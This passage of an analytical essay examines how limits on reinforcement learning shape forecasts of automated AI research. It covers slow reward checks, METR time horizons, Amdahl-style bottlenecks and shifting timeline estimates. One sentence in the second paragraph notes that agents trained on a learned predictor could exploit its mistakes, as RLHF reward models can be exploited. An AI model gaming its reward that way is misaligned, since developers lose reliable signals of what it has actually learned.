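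Slow checks also limit how many attempts RL can learn from. Suppose the reward for a proposed training method comes from a run of 1,000 GPU-hours, at $2 an hour. Checking 5.3 million proposals, the number of attempts R1-Zero made, would cost about $10.6 billion. That is over half of what OpenAI will spend on research and development compute in 2026, according to one projection. A developer could afford a few thousand such checks, so RL would have to learn from far fewer attempts than it does in mathematics.

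Shorter runs take less compute but can reward the wrong choice, as they would have when Khatri and colleagues tested larger batches and longer rollouts. A developer could instead train a second model to predict the results of experiments and use its predictions as the reward. Each check would then take almost no compute, but agents could learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, as can happen with reward models in RLHF.

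METR's November update also included some hard-to-score tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI abilities, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, so developers have some way of teaching this kind of work. Progress on these tasks is harder to measure and forecast, though.

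### From a benchmark to a research team

An agent with a time horizon of 27 hours can't necessarily do 27 hours of a researcher's work. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research and how fast that is improving.

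The gap is smaller at 50% success, the level METR normally reports. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a horizon of around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. As Naam notes, METR had expected experts to be up to ten times faster than its human testers on some tasks, because the experts already know the project. Differences in how people measure task length could therefore account for much of the gap.

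Agents are also improving on OpenAI's real tasks. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two- to four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. By October they did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at that level of success more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds that task length at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October. Agents' ability to sometimes complete long tasks seems to be improving faster than their reliability on short ones. This kind of progress is more useful when a person can easily check the result than when the work has to run unsupervised.

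Research as a whole also speeds up less than the parts that agents do. Suppose agents do 60% of the work ten times faster, while people do the other 40% at the usual speed. The whole job then takes 46% as long, which makes research 2.2 times as fast. Even if agents did their share instantly, research would be only 2.5 times as fast. Something similar may be happening at Anthropic, where employees in informal polls estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, while METR estimates a speedup of about two times for the company. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, but bottlenecks of this kind would produce such a gap even if the employees' answers were accurate.

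RL on checkable tasks can therefore speed up research considerably before research is fully automated. Full automation also requires models that can do the remaining 40%, which probably includes much of the work with slow or disputed rewards. This is why forecasts of full automation vary more than forecasts of coding ability.

### How forecasting models treat RL

Most current forecasts don't estimate RL's efficiency separately. The AI Futures Project, for example, estimates how much effective compute (training compute combined with improvements in algorithms) a milestone requires. RL affects the forecast mainly through the trends forecasters use to make that estimate.

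Its model of December 2025, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model. A major reason was that it expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

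months remaining = doubling time × log2[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. These estimates would put its arrival 5 × log2(19), or about 21, months away, in May 2028. The overall forecasts, which also used time horizons and revenue, ranged from late 2027 to early 2030.

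The METR assessment then sharply changed the group's view. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of this below 4%. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with this technology would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

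| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development by the start of 2029 | About 25% |
| Later in 2025 | Greenblatt | The same | About 15% |
| April 2026 | Greenblatt | The same, by the end of 2028 | Just under 30% |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated Coder | Median January 2029 |
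| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Median January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |

Greenblatt's 2025 estimates come from Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, where Greenblatt also expected compute growth to begin slowing around 2029. Greenblatt roughly halved the probability of very early automation during 2025 and then almost doubled it, as software agents improved faster than expected. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the AI Futures Project's update but warns against treating 2027 as the baseline, because small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can move the date a lot.

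That caution seems right, because the November forecast depends heavily on one assessment of one company, whose most informative evidence is secret, and on an index of tasks that are easy to verify. Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of extrapolating the index and got dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than if they were independent. Several also rely on AI developing research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, which is among the hardest abilities to reward automatically.

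Two arguments for later dates concern RL more directly. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, sees a contradiction between short timelines and heavy spending on RL environments. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, developers are wasting effort by training them in advance to use spreadsheets and web browsers. Otherwise, models will keep needing such training for each new kind of work. The second case is a good reason to expect slow progress across the whole economy, but a weaker one for AI research, because developers need only train models in the skills of one profession. Those models could then help build environments for other professions.

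*Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current growth in compute beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that natural text for pretraining will run out around the same time. Repeating this decade's increase in pretraining compute would then take until about 2050. If RL mainly brings out abilities that pretraining has already created, it can't make up for slower pretraining, and AI that hasn't reached the crucial milestones before the slowdown might take decades more to reach them. If RL can teach general new abilities, or if AI has already begun to automate research, the slowdown matters much less. How much RL can teach therefore affects forecasts for the 2030s more than those for 2027.

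| Assumption about RL | Effect on timelines | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A modest number of tasks is enough for work with cheap, reliable checks | Shorter, mainly for programming and mathematics | Epoch AI found faster progress in these fields, but OpenAI's agents still fail at many real coding tasks |
| RL compute can keep growing tenfold every four months | Much shorter | This is impossible after parity unless total compute grows as fast |
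| RL compute now grows only as fast as total compute | Longer, if growth in RL compute drove recent progress | This is probably true of the leading developers, but METR's trend shows no clear slowdown |
| Returns to RL are as poor as Ord estimates | Longer, unless better algorithms compensate | The exchange rate is uncertain by a factor of about a thousand |
| RL mostly brings out abilities from pretraining | Little change before about 2028, longer afterwards | Short academic runs support it, while some controlled experiments contradict it |
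| Skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones | Shorter | Small models improved on slightly longer chains, but nobody has tested month-long projects |
| RL can't teach research judgment without quick rewards | Longer for full automation, with less effect on partial automation | METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though models are improving on hard-to-score tasks |
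| AI helps researchers find better training methods | Shorter, possibly by years | METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI |
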